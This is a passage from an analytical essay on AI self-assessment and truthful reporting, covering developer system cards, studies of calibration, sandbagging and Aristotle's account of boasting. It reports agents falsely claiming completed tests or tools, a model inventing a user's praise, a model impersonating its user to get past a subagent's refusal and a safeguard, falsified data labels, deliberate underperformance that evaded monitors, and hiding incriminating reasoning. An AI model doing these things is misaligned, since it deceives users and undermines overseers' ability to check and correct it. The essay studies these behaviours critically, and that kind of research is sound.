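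One of the nine evaluations measured ability in different academic subjects. When the models could see the questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their results at 0.43, and their predictions about AI systems in general correlated at 0.40. The average of the other models' actual scores, which requires no prediction from the model being assessed, correlated with that model's results at 0.83.

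This doesn't show that models have no knowledge of their own abilities. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in the ability scores was specific to a particular model. Models mostly find the same subjects hard, so a model with a good general picture of AI systems would already know most of what these scores could show about itself. The negative result is stronger for some kinds of conduct, where models differ much more.

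Models predicted higher ability scores and lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI systems in general. For harmful behaviour, the difference averaged 15 points when the models had only a description of the situation. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on the exact size of the difference.

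Their study included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the newest models any of these researchers tested. All three are older than the leading models of October 2026. On the evaluations that allowed a comparison, the three were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller models in the study, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. The other studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps they found may be larger or smaller in current models.

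### Can training improve self-assessment?

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six small models to choose, before answering, between solving a problem and handing it to a stronger system. They first had each model attempt every problem five times to find out which ones it could solve. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if the model got it right at least once, but a multiple-choice science question required three correct attempts because it is easier to get right by luck.

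This sort of training can change the ability the model is learning to judge. In the simplest method, the researchers trained the models to reproduce the right choice for each problem. On average, the models then kept 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. OLMo2-7B kept 2.1% of its mathematics performance. Many of the choices it had learned were then wrong, because it could no longer solve the problems.

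Models trained by reinforcement learning judged their own abilities more accurately, in most cases, than models trained by imitation. Here the model writes out its reasons, makes a choice, and receives a reward if the choice matches what it could originally do. The models trained this way kept about 100% of their performance. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.80 on a measure that weights solvable and unsolvable problems equally and reaches 1 when every choice is right.

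The researchers also trained a version of Qwen3-4B to imitate a stronger model's explanations, and its results were close to the example of the ten tasks. It chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, a gap of less than a percentage point. But only 79.0% of its choices about whether to attempt a problem were right, while attempting every problem would have been right 81.8% of the time. The version trained by reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

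Yang and colleagues tested whether two trained Qwen3 models had learned about their own abilities or only which problems are hard for language models in general. On 722 programming problems, they compared the models' choices with the models' own success rates and with those of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The choices correlated with the models' own success at between 0.22 and 0.32 when OLMoE's results were held constant, but with OLMoE's success at only 0.04 to 0.09 when the models' own results were held constant. The choices therefore partly reflected the abilities of the particular model making them. The models had trained only on mathematics or science, so what they learned also carried over to programming.

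Blandfort and Pawar had less success when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the predictions they had practised, but the improvement did not extend widely to other predictions, and the training also changed the models' behaviour. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues showed the model one problem at a time and asked about that problem, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates of behaviour across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that nothing inside a model represents such a rate when it answers.

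Yang and colleagues trained only small models, of up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Better self-assessment is already useful in models of that size. Qwen3-4B alone got 69% of a set of mathematics problems right, and a much larger model got 86%. When the trained Qwen3-4B decided which problems to pass on to the larger model, the pair got 80%, compared with 72% when the same number of problems were passed on at random.

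## Do AI systems report their work and their limits truthfully?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to edit files, run commands or search the web. When it reports on finished work, it has a record of what it did, whereas a model that predicts a 90% chance of success and then fails may have had no evidence that the prediction was wrong. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a payroll program and run the tests. If the agent replies "All 42 tests pass" but its record contains no test run, the record contradicts the report.

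Researchers can therefore show that such a report is false more easily than they can explain why the agent wrote it. The agent might have written the sentence to get its work accepted, because it misread a long record, or because programmers usually end such messages that way.

### Claiming work that was never done

Developers test new models for false reports and publish the results in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such tests. In the first, testers give a model coding tasks and measure how often its final message misrepresents what happened. The message might describe an action the model never completed, a check it never ran, a tool it doesn't have, or background work that isn't happening. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra.

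The second test gives the model a question that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge this in its final message. Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

The missing search tool serves the same purpose as the invented terms in Paulhus's questionnaire, since any claim to have used it must be false. OpenAI also counts it as a failure when a model answers from memory without saying that it didn't search. Such a model has said nothing false about its work, but a user who asked for today's exchange rate will assume that the model looked it up.

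These ratios don't show how common false reports are. A fourfold difference could mean 40% versus 10%, or 0.4% versus 0.1%. OpenAI also chose coding tasks that were likely to provoke false reports, and left out the standing instructions against deception that its products give the model. A programmer using those products should see false reports less often than the testers did.

To test its models under conditions closer to ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Sol and Astra each wrote a new last turn for every conversation, and another language model imitated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then graded any misconduct from 0 to 4. The low grades include overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success. Astra received a grade of 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the tasks (about 7,400), and Sol on 19.46% (about 10,600). These grades also cover other faults,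 so neither figure is a rate of false reports, but OpenAI says flags for deception and concealed uncertainty were among those that fell.

The replay was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the genuine turn from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Some of Astra's good conduct may have depended on this awareness.

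Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, also reports that the model is less likely than earlier Claude models to claim falsely that it has completed a task, or to invent inputs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the tests on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, explains that inventing inputs includes claiming to have tools that nobody provided and making up missing content. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a contract but forgets to attach it, a model might write one anyway, and so claim to have read something it had not.

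A model can also give a false impression of its work without stating anything false. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes used answers that had leaked into its coding environment without telling the user, who would then think the model had worked out the solution. It did this about as often as most earlier models, but much less often than Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behaviour audit. According to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026), the audit has about 2,000 scenarios, and the model did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. The audit covers many kinds of misconduct, so a good overall score is weak evidence about false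 reports in particular. Anthropic has also added impossible tasks to its tests, which are more useful here because any claim to have finished such a task is false.

A model can improve on some kinds of overclaiming without improving on others. *GPT 5.5*, by the commentator thezvi, discusses OpenAI's results for that model on conversations resembling real use. The model presented partial answers as complete less often than before and fabricated fewer tool results, but the monitor flagged more answers as overconfident. OpenAI suspected that the monitor's false-alarm rate differed between the models being compared. If the rise in overconfidence was real, training had made the model's reports of its work more truthful without making its confidence more accurate.

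Most of these results come from companies testing their own products. METR (2026), an independent organisation, examined Opus 5.5 before its release to study how far the model could speed up AI research, but did not try to assess its alignment, which would include its honesty. Outside testers can find things that developers miss. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught several recent incidents of misconduct by its models.

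### The alert counter

Anthropic monitors how its models behave inside the company, and its system card for Fable 5.1 describes several false reports. In one case, someone had asked the model to count consecutive alerts that received no human response, to show how long people had been missing or ignoring a problem. Each new alert should have added one to the count, and a human reply should have reset it to zero.

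The model reset the count to zero. It reported that a user, whom it named, had told it "well done Claude!", but it had made up both the message and the name. If fourteen alerts had gone unanswered, anyone who checked the counter afterwards would have thought somebody was dealing with them.

Anthropic classes this as erratic and fairly harmless behaviour, of a kind it found in fewer than one in 100,000 of the outputs it monitored. It doesn't publish the model's reasoning, so any explanation is partly a guess. Pretence seems unlikely, even though the invented message is flattering, because the model had no obvious use for the praise and nothing to gain from a lower count. An ordinary misreading would require a real message, and Anthropic mentions none.

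Imitation is more plausible. In workplace chats, people often answer automatic messages with thanks or a joke, and language models learn from such text to predict what usually comes next. The model may have produced a typical reply and then treated it as real. Researchers could test this by removing everything that looks like office chat and replaying the alerts many times. If the invented replies disappeared, that would support imitation. If they appeared mainly when a high count would reflect badly on the model, pretence would become more likely.

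A second incident looks much more like pretence. A user told Fable 5.1 to post a code review with a one-word message, "post". The model gave the job to a subagent, another AI agent working under it, which refused because the order had not come directly from a user. Fable 5.1 noted in its reasoning that a new subagent might accept the instruction if it seemed to come from the user. It then wrote to a new subagent in the user's name, claiming "I wrote the body and the six inline comments myself", though the user had written neither. Another safeguard blocked the command.

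In this case the model falsely credited the user with comments that the model had presumably written itself. It did this so that it could finish the job, and that purpose appeared in its reasoning beforehand. A tester who looked only for exaggerated achievements would have missed the false statement, because the model wasn't claiming too much for itself.

The evidence is less clear in a third incident. Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval before it could delete something. It quoted the user approving the deletion, but the user had never written those words. The user had sent some kind of approval message, so the model may have been paraphrasing, as people often do when they report a conversation. A paraphrase in quotation marks would usually do little harm, but the exact words mattered here because the check existed to confirm that the user had agreed to this particular deletion.

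### Telling pretence from mistake

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, tested GPT-6 Astra with something like the warning about fictitious items used in the questionnaire studies. The results are in OpenAI's system card.

Apollo had Astra label data in a simulated research task. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In another 20,000 runs, Apollo explained in the instructions the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. At the earlier rate, about 34 of these runs would have contained false labels, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

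This counts against the idea that Astra couldn't help making the false labels, since it evidently could label correctly when its instructions gave it a reason to. But a careless worker can also take more care when given a reason to be accurate, so the result doesn't prove pretence. Apollo is cautious about the result too, because it had only three days for all its tests and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% or 50.6% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo therefore thinks the low rates of misconduct it found are not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

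In some runs, Apollo asked follow-up questions, and the model repeated its false claims or did not correct them. A person who does this after a chance to check his work looks dishonest. The same behavior is weaker evidence of dishonesty in a language model, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models trust an answer more when it appears in their own turn of a conversation. A model might repeat a false claim simply because it has already made it.

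The reasoning a model writes before it answers can be better evidence, as it was in the code review, but it may leave out whatever produced the answer. OpenAI found that Astra could control the contents of its reasoning much better than Sol could, and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could also control its reasoning more reliably than most earlier Claude models. Reasoning that looks honest is becoming weaker evidence of honesty, though a stated plan to deceive is still strong evidence of pretence.

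Researchers can also examine activity inside the network instead of the text it produces. Anthropic says this kind of analysis found "knowing fabrication" in Mythos 5.1, as it had in earlier models. If that description is right, the model sometimes makes things up while its internal activity represents them as invented. That would be the most direct evidence that some false reports are not mistakes. It would not show the purpose of the fabrication, since people can knowingly make things up without meaning to deceive, as novelists do.

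In a simpler experiment, researchers could give an agent many versions of the payroll task, remove the test run from the record in half of them, and see whether its reports change. If the agent wrote "All 42 tests pass" equally often in both halves, it would be ignoring the record and probably following the usual form of such messages. If it made the false claim mainly when the record was long or confusing, the claim would look like a mistake. If it made the claim mainly when it expected nobody to check, pretence would be the best explanation.

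Imitation is easiest to see in reports of background work. A chatbot that does nothing between messages is making a false claim when it writes "I'm still working on it and will send it tonight." It learned to write this from people, who could keep working between messages.

Training can also encourage false reports without giving the model an aim of deceiving users. If the program that grades an agent checks only its final message, a false "All 42 tests pass" may score as high as a true one, and the agent will learn to write it whether or not it has run the tests. This is close to the argument that tests reward guessing when they give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI attributes most misconduct in coding to overeagerness to finish the task and to interpreting users' instructions too permissively. Neither requires an intent to deceive, but a user who relies on the false report is still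 misled.

### When a model says it can't

The statement "I can't open files" understates a model's ability if the model has a working tool for opening them. It can be as clearly false as a claim to have run a test that was never run, because the list of available tools is in the model's context.

A statement of inability is easy to confuse with a refusal. When a shop assistant says "I can't give you a refund", he may mean that the till can't process one or that the manager has forbidden it. A model's reply "I can't help with that" may likewise mean that it is unable to help or that it is declining to. The reply "I won't" would indicate a refusal without implying anything about the model's ability.

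OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that this model rarely refused them. These results don't show how often a model misdescribes what it can do, because a model that rarely refuses could still deny having tools that it has.

A model that falsely says it cannot search the web or open files may have overlooked the tool in a long list. It may also be imitating older chatbots, which could not do these things and said so in text the newer model probably learned from. Researchers could test these explanations by moving the tool to the top of the list, which should correct an oversight but do less to change a habitual phrase.

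An AI system can also falsely deny an ability, especially when someone asks it to. A company could instruct its assistant to tell customers that it can't issue refunds when it can. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do, if it judges that the falsehoods will do little harm. Anthropic does not say that these included false claims of inability, but a model that makes other false statements on instruction might make these too. A company that gave such an instruction would share responsibility for the falsehood.

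A model that says "I don't know" when it does know is also claiming too little. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it had to answer without looking anything up. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions, with 45 right and 15 wrong, and a second answers 70, with 50 right and 20 wrong. If the score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, each model scores 30. The second model gives five correct answers that the first withheld, but also gives five more wrong ones. A developer who looked only at wrong answers would prefer the first model and might not notice that it understates what it can answer.

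### The same warning on every answer

Many chatbots add a general warning to their answers, such as "I'm only an AI and may be wrong, so please consult a professional." The warning is true, because any answer might be wrong, but it becomes a problem when the model gives it regardless of how reliable the answer is.

If a model answers 100 medical questions, gets 90 right and attaches the same warning to every answer, the warning doesn't help a patient find the ten wrong ones. Suppose the model instead warned about only 20 answers, including eight of the wrong ones. A flagged answer would then have a 40% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one a 2.5% chance (2 in 80), so the patient would know which answers to check first.

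A blanket warning may also mislead people. Listeners usually assume that a speaker has a reason for adding a qualification, so a patient who sees the warning for the first time may think that this answer in particular is uncertain. After seeing many warnings, he will probably stop reading them, even when he needs one.

OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than earlier models to add excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats. This is progress, but a model that adds fewer caveats isn't necessarily better at putting them in the right places. To check whether it is, testers would have to compare the error rates of answers with and without caveats. If caveats were equally common on right and wrong answers, the model would probably be repeating a formula it learned in training, and there would be little reason to suspect false modesty.

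When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its own circumstances, the model often warned that it might be answering positively only because it had been trained to. Blandfort and Pawar found that models describe their own conduct poorly, so this warning is reasonable every time the model gives such an answer.

### Strategic underperformance

A model can give a false impression of inability through its performance rather than its statements. In strategic underperformance, or sandbagging, an AI system does worse on a test than it could because the result serves some end. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because developers use the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model hid its skill at breaking into computers, its developer might release it with too few safeguards.

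OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was able to underperform in evaluations without detection. OpenAI found this in adversarial tests, where it deliberately pushed the model to evade monitoring. The finding is good evidence that Astra can hide its abilities, but it does not show that the model would do so unprompted.

The evidence on whether AI systems underperform without being prompted to is weaker but mostly reassuring. Anthropic's monitoring of Fable 5.1 found no instances, and its other analyses of the model found little sign of this behavior. In a related test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found no instances of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

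These searches can miss cases, and how many they miss is hard to estimate. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, discusses an earlier check in which Anthropic had a model look for sandbagging in 1,000 randomly chosen test transcripts. Even if such a check never missed a case and found none, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, because at that rate a random sample of 1,000 would contain no cases about 5% of the time. A real check can miss cases because it has to recognise deliberate failure from what the model writes. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would underperform on purpose and never mention it in its reasoning. thezvi doubts this will remain true, especially when the stakes are highest.

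Understating is harder to detect than false reporting because a model with a low score may lack the ability to do better. As OpenAI points out, someone who sees only a model's actions can't conclusively tell whether it failed on purpose. If a model claims to have run a test it never ran, the claim is false whatever its motive, but a low score is evidence of understating only if the model could have scored higher.

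Comparing a low score with a model's other results helps only a little in telling whether the model underperformed on purpose, because a model that sandbagged selectively would also do well in some settings and badly in others. thezvi thinks that a low score Opus 4.6 got in one test was almost certainly not sandbagging, because the model scored well in other settings. That is reasonable if a model hiding its abilities would hide them in every setting.

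### Which side do developers measure?

The section on deceiving users in OpenAI's system card contains two tests, both of which mainly look for overclaiming. The coding test covers false reports of tool access, so it could also catch a model that denies having a tool, but OpenAI counts all the misleading reports together. Developers do look for one kind of understatement, strategic underperformance, which could hide a dangerous ability. Neither OpenAI's safety overview of Astra nor Anthropic's summary of its findings on Mythos 5.1 mentions ordinary false claims of inability. These are only two companies' summaries, and other researchers may have measured such claims more thoroughly.

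Developers have good reason to address false reports of completed work first. OpenAI argues that a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and that such deception may indicate a general tendency to put finishing a task ahead of safety. An unnecessary "I can't" usually wastes some of the user's time, and he can often ask again or look elsewhere. But he may never discover that the model could have helped him, so user complaints will tend to understate the problem.

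When a task depends on a tool, false claims of inability should be about as easy to measure as false claims of success. Testers could repeat OpenAI's search test with the tool working and count how often the model says it can't look anything up. For a skill such as solving mathematics problems, testers would first have to find out what the model can do, as Yang and colleagues did with repeated attempts. If the model then said it couldn't solve a problem it had usually solved, it would be understating its ability, though the testers would still have to find out why.

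## Do Aristotle's terms fit an AI system, and should it lean towards understatement?

An agent that reports 42 passing tests when it ran none has overclaimed, whatever produced the sentence. Calling it a boaster also implies that it acted by choice and from a settled state of character, as Aristotle's boaster does. He requires the same of virtue in general. In Book II he says that a person can write something grammatical by chance or at somebody else's prompting, and the writing is just as good. But to act justly, a person must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging state.

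### What in a language model could meet these conditions?

Of Aristotle's terms, a settled state is the easiest to find in an AI system. Once training ends, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour stay fixed, and every copy of the model shares them. In Apollo's labelling test, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data far more often than GPT-6 Astra, which looks like a difference in disposition. Training resembles Aristotle's account of habit up to a point, since a model produces many answers and the rewards make it more likely to produce answers like the good ones.

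But Aristotle wants a state that holds firm across situations, and the accuracy of models depends on things that should not affect it. Models treat an answer as more reliable when it appears in their own turn of a conversation. Astra stopped falsifying labels altogether once the instructions explained the harm that bad data would do, but a lover of truth would not have needed that explanation.

Choice is harder to attribute to an AI system. In Book III Aristotle describes it as deliberate desire for things in our power, and says that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose. The best candidate in a language model is the reasoning it writes before it acts. Before Claude Fable 5.1 sent a message in a user's name, it had written in its reasoning that a new subagent might accept the order if it seemed to come from the user. This resembles deliberation, with an end, an obstacle and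 a way round it. But the text of the reasoning can't settle whether anything in the model amounts to desire.

Aristotle's truthful person loves truth, and it is hard to tell whether an AI model does. Developers reward models for accurate answers, but this doesn't show that a model is accurate only for the reward, because Aristotle thinks people also learn to act well through pleasure and pain before they care about acting well. A model's behaviour when no reward will follow is better evidence. If, after training, it admits a failure that nobody would have noticed, it gets nothing for the admission. But it could still be acting from a habit formed by earlier rewards, without caring about truth.

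Aristotle's account of motives is the part that fits an AI system least well. He sorts boasters by whether they boast for money, for honour or for no further purpose. A language model has no money of its own, and nobody knows whether it could enjoy praise. OpenAI attributes most of its models' misconduct in coding to overeagerness to finish the task, a motive Aristotle doesn't list. If a model's false report merely copies the usual form of such messages, the model has no aim in making it, but it still differs from Aristotle's aimless boaster, who enjoys falsehood.

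### Does boasting need a chooser?

On a strict reading of the condition of choice, the vice terms do not apply to AI systems. A balance that reads two drachmas heavy gives false weights, but the shopkeeper who knows about the error is the cheat. On this reading, an overconfident model is like the inaccurate balance. Calling it boastful suggests that it wants admiration, and may lead its developers to look for a motive when they should be looking at how they graded its answers.

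The comparison with a balance is limited, though, because a balance errs by the same amount whoever is buying. The message that Fable 5.1 wrote in the user's name was false in just the way that would get past the first subagent's refusal.

The opposite view is that a stable disposition is enough, whatever produces it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a general version of this view, holding that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does. Aristotle gives the view some support in his chapter on wit, where he remarks that "as bodies are discriminated by their movements, so too are characters". People can't see another person's choice directly, so they infer it from how he behaves in many situations, including some where he has nothing to gain.

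Even if we infer choice from behaviour, we still need the concept of choice, because a soldier who holds the line only for fear of his officer looks brave but isn't. Someone who defines character by dispositions to behave can answer that this soldier will run when the officer leaves, so the difference in choice does show in behaviour. This is a good answer, and researchers could apply it to models by varying the stakes, the audience and the chance of detection. If a model often made false claims when they would bring an advantage and go unnoticed, but rarely otherwise, even someone who doubted that it wanted anything could fairly call it a boaster.

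The evidence from Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo falls short of this. Overconfidence on hard tasks is models' most consistent tendency of this kind, but it shows no sign of a purpose. The false statement in the code review had the clearest purpose, but it was a single incident, and it credited the user with work the model had presumably done. Sol's false labels come closest because they were frequent, but careless work might explain them. "Overclaiming" and "understating" are therefore better words for what models do now, because they describe the error without assuming a purpose.

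### When the developer makes the claim

Theophrastus's boastful man gets a stranger to add up his gifts to the poor. The stranger does the sum, but the man who supplied the figures is the one boasting. Similarly, the boaster in a case of AI overclaiming may be the company that speaks for the system. The people who run a company deliberate, choose their words, and can gain money and reputation, so Aristotle's conditions can apply to them without special difficulty. It is harder to show that a particular company meets those conditions.

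A dispute that began in September 2026 is a good example. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The gene for that enzyme sits beside a run of repeated DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

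According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries a CNN report, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 examples, then narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed the repeats and filed a report for people to review. Human scientists then analysed the finding and did the laboratory work.

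Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN that he had put drafts of his dissertation and material on these systems into his private account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and says he could not prove that it did. He suggests that information from his team may have reached the model in training, but thinks it more plausible that the search relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

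Anthropic's best evidence is in its technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that the records of the agents' sessions show Claude finding the system by examining the DNA itself and recognising the odd repeats. They connect this with signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. If they are right, the agent was not simply reciting a description it had learned, though something it learned in training could still have made it more likely to treat the repeats as worth reporting.

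The session records also can't show how much the researchers contributed by deciding where to look. They chose reverse transcriptases as their test case, and knew that in bacteria these enzymes often come with a partner protein and non-coding RNA. The new system has a partner gene too, and its repeats seem to produce distinct RNAs. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London is more impressed by the model's part, because it had to judge for itself what was interesting in the data.

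Anthropic could test Mestre's first suggestion by repeating the search with a model whose training data ended before he began using Claude. If that model also reported the repeats, his drafts could not have been the source. His second suggestion would need a different test, such as giving the agents a list of many enzyme families and letting them choose which to search.

If Mestre's work did come first, the system was less novel than Anthropic said. But the company could not have learned this from published papers, and an honest mistake is not a boast. The charge of boasting is strongest if much of the work depended on the researchers' expertise. "Autonomously" would then credit Claude with more than it did, and the people responsible for the word could have known this, because the researchers knew what they had contributed.

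Against the charge, Anthropic published several facts that make the discovery look smaller, whereas Theophrastus's man on the pier never volunteers his bank balance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company acknowledged earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Claude only appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the finding "preliminary" and mentions a Stanford team that independently described a comparable but distinct system. Anthropic also said that nobody yet knows what the system does.

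However, the more cautious statements don't cancel the bolder ones. On social media, Amodei announced a "Claude-led discovery" of what he suspected might be a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the company's announcement. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results do not demonstrate gene editing. A reader who saw only the headline would have seen only the boldest version of the claim.

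Anthropic had something to gain, since it sells a version of Claude for scientific research. Autonomy also resembles the skills that Aristotle's boasters claim when they pose as a seer, sage or doctor, because customers value it and outsiders can't easily check it. But having something to gain doesn't prove that gain was the motive. On the published evidence, Anthropic probably overclaimed when it used the word "autonomously", but nobody has shown that it did so knowingly.

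Its next biological claim raised the same question. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a report in *Science*, describes a search of 15 billion proteins for relatives of the protein that forms vaults, barrel-shaped structures in animal cells. Researchers put candidate genes into bacteria and got 15 proteins they could purify. Seven of these assembled into vault-like particles. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, found it hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money. Anthropic admitted that Claude had sometimes come up with useless ideas.

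The developer can't be the boaster in every case. If a company instructs its assistant to tell customers that it never makes mistakes, the boast is the company's. But when a model falsely reports "All 42 tests pass", nobody at the developer chose that sentence, and OpenAI measures such reports to reduce them. A developer that trains its models carelessly is not pretending, though it may deserve blame for the false reports that follow.

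### What the developers ask of their models

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks it to be calibrated, which means acknowledging when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. This closely resembles Aristotle's "neither more nor less", though Anthropic's standard compares a statement with the model's own confidence, while Aristotle compares it with the facts. The constitution also asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, and not to withhold effort secretly, which rules out both false reports of finished work and strategic underperformance.

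The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say a model should express uncertainty about questions that exceed its knowledge or reasoning ability. As a rule of thumb, the model should mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. The document ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst, a confident wrong answer.

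Under that ranking, a needless hedge turns the best outcome into the second best. But the ranking doesn't measure how much worse each outcome is than the one before, so it can't determine how much a model should hedge when its answer may be wrong. Neither company asks models to lean towards understatement in general.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Aristotle recommended leaning towards understatement because exaggerations weary people, and Aquinas added that restraint pleases them. Both reasons concern how pleasant someone is to be around, so they don't obviously apply when a user asks an agent for its chance of success and is about to act on the answer.

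Suppose that user gains 10 if a delegated task succeeds, loses 20 if it fails, and neither gains nor loses by doing without the agent. If the chance of success is *p*, the user's average gain from delegating is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20. This is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds, so a user who believes the agent's stated chance of success should delegate only when it is above two-thirds.

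If the true chance is 0.5 and the agent states 0.75, the user delegates and loses 5 on average. If the true chance is 0.75 and the agent states 0.6, the user keeps the task and forgoes 2.5. The overclaim does the user twice as much harm, which looks like an argument for leaning towards understatement.

But the difference comes from how far the true chance is from two-thirds, not from the direction of the error. When a misstatement leads the user to the wrong decision, he is worse off by 30 times that distance. A true chance of 0.5 is twice as far from two-thirds as 0.75 is. If the true chance were five-sixths and the agent stated 0.6, the user would forgo 5, as much as he lost by the overclaim. The two-thirds threshold already accounts for failure hurting more than success helps, so an agent that lowers its estimate for the same reason counts it twice.

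Overclaiming can still do more damage in the worst case. An agent that is certain to fail can make this user lose 20 by overstating its chances, while one that is certain to succeed can make him miss a gain of only 10 by understating them. If the gain were 20 and the loss 10, understatement could do more damage.

Researchers often score estimates in a way that ignores all this. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated chance and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If an agent states *q* and the true chance is *p*, its expected score is

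*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term depends only on the task, so the agent can't change it by stating a different figure. The other term, (*q* − *p*)², is the extra penalty for misstating the chance. It is 0 when the agent states the true chance, and because it is a square, it is the same for an overstatement and an understatement of equal size.

| True chance | Stated chance | What the user does | Average cost to him | Excess Brier penalty |
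|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | Delegates | 5 | 0.0625 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | Keeps the task | 2.5 | 0.0225 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | Keeps the task | 2.5 | 0.0625 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | Delegates | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | Keeps the task | 1 | 0.0025 |

The penalty is therefore a poor measure of how much an error harms this user. Understating 0.95 as 0.70 receives a large penalty but does him no harm, because he delegates either way. Understating 0.70 as 0.65 receives almost no penalty but changes his decision. Developers still have a good reason to use the score, because they don't know what each user stands to gain or lose, and an agent that minimises the score will state the true chance to everyone.

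### Should the agent leave caution to the user?

The main argument for the exact figure is that users differ. Someone who wants a rough draft might gain 10 from a good one and lose only 2 from reading a bad one, so he should delegate whenever the chance of a good one is above one-sixth. An agent that lowers every estimate by 0.15 would report a true chance of 0.3 as 0.15, and he would then not delegate a task with an expected gain of 1.6. No single lean suits both him and the user who stands to lose 20.

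Understatements also add up when one agent reports to another. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 chance of finishing a job but reports 0.75 to a second agent that coordinates the work. The second agent, also being careful, tells the user 0.6. The user who stands to lose 20 now declines a job worth 7 to him, although each agent lowered the estimate by only 0.15.

Some apparent leans towards understatement are corrections. If an agent's first guesses of 75% come true only 60% of the time, it should report 60%, just as a man who tends to add two victories to his count should subtract two. Models often overrate themselves on hard tasks, so many of them should probably lower their estimates there. But they should stop once their estimates match the results, and models that underrate themselves on easy tasks should raise their estimates there.

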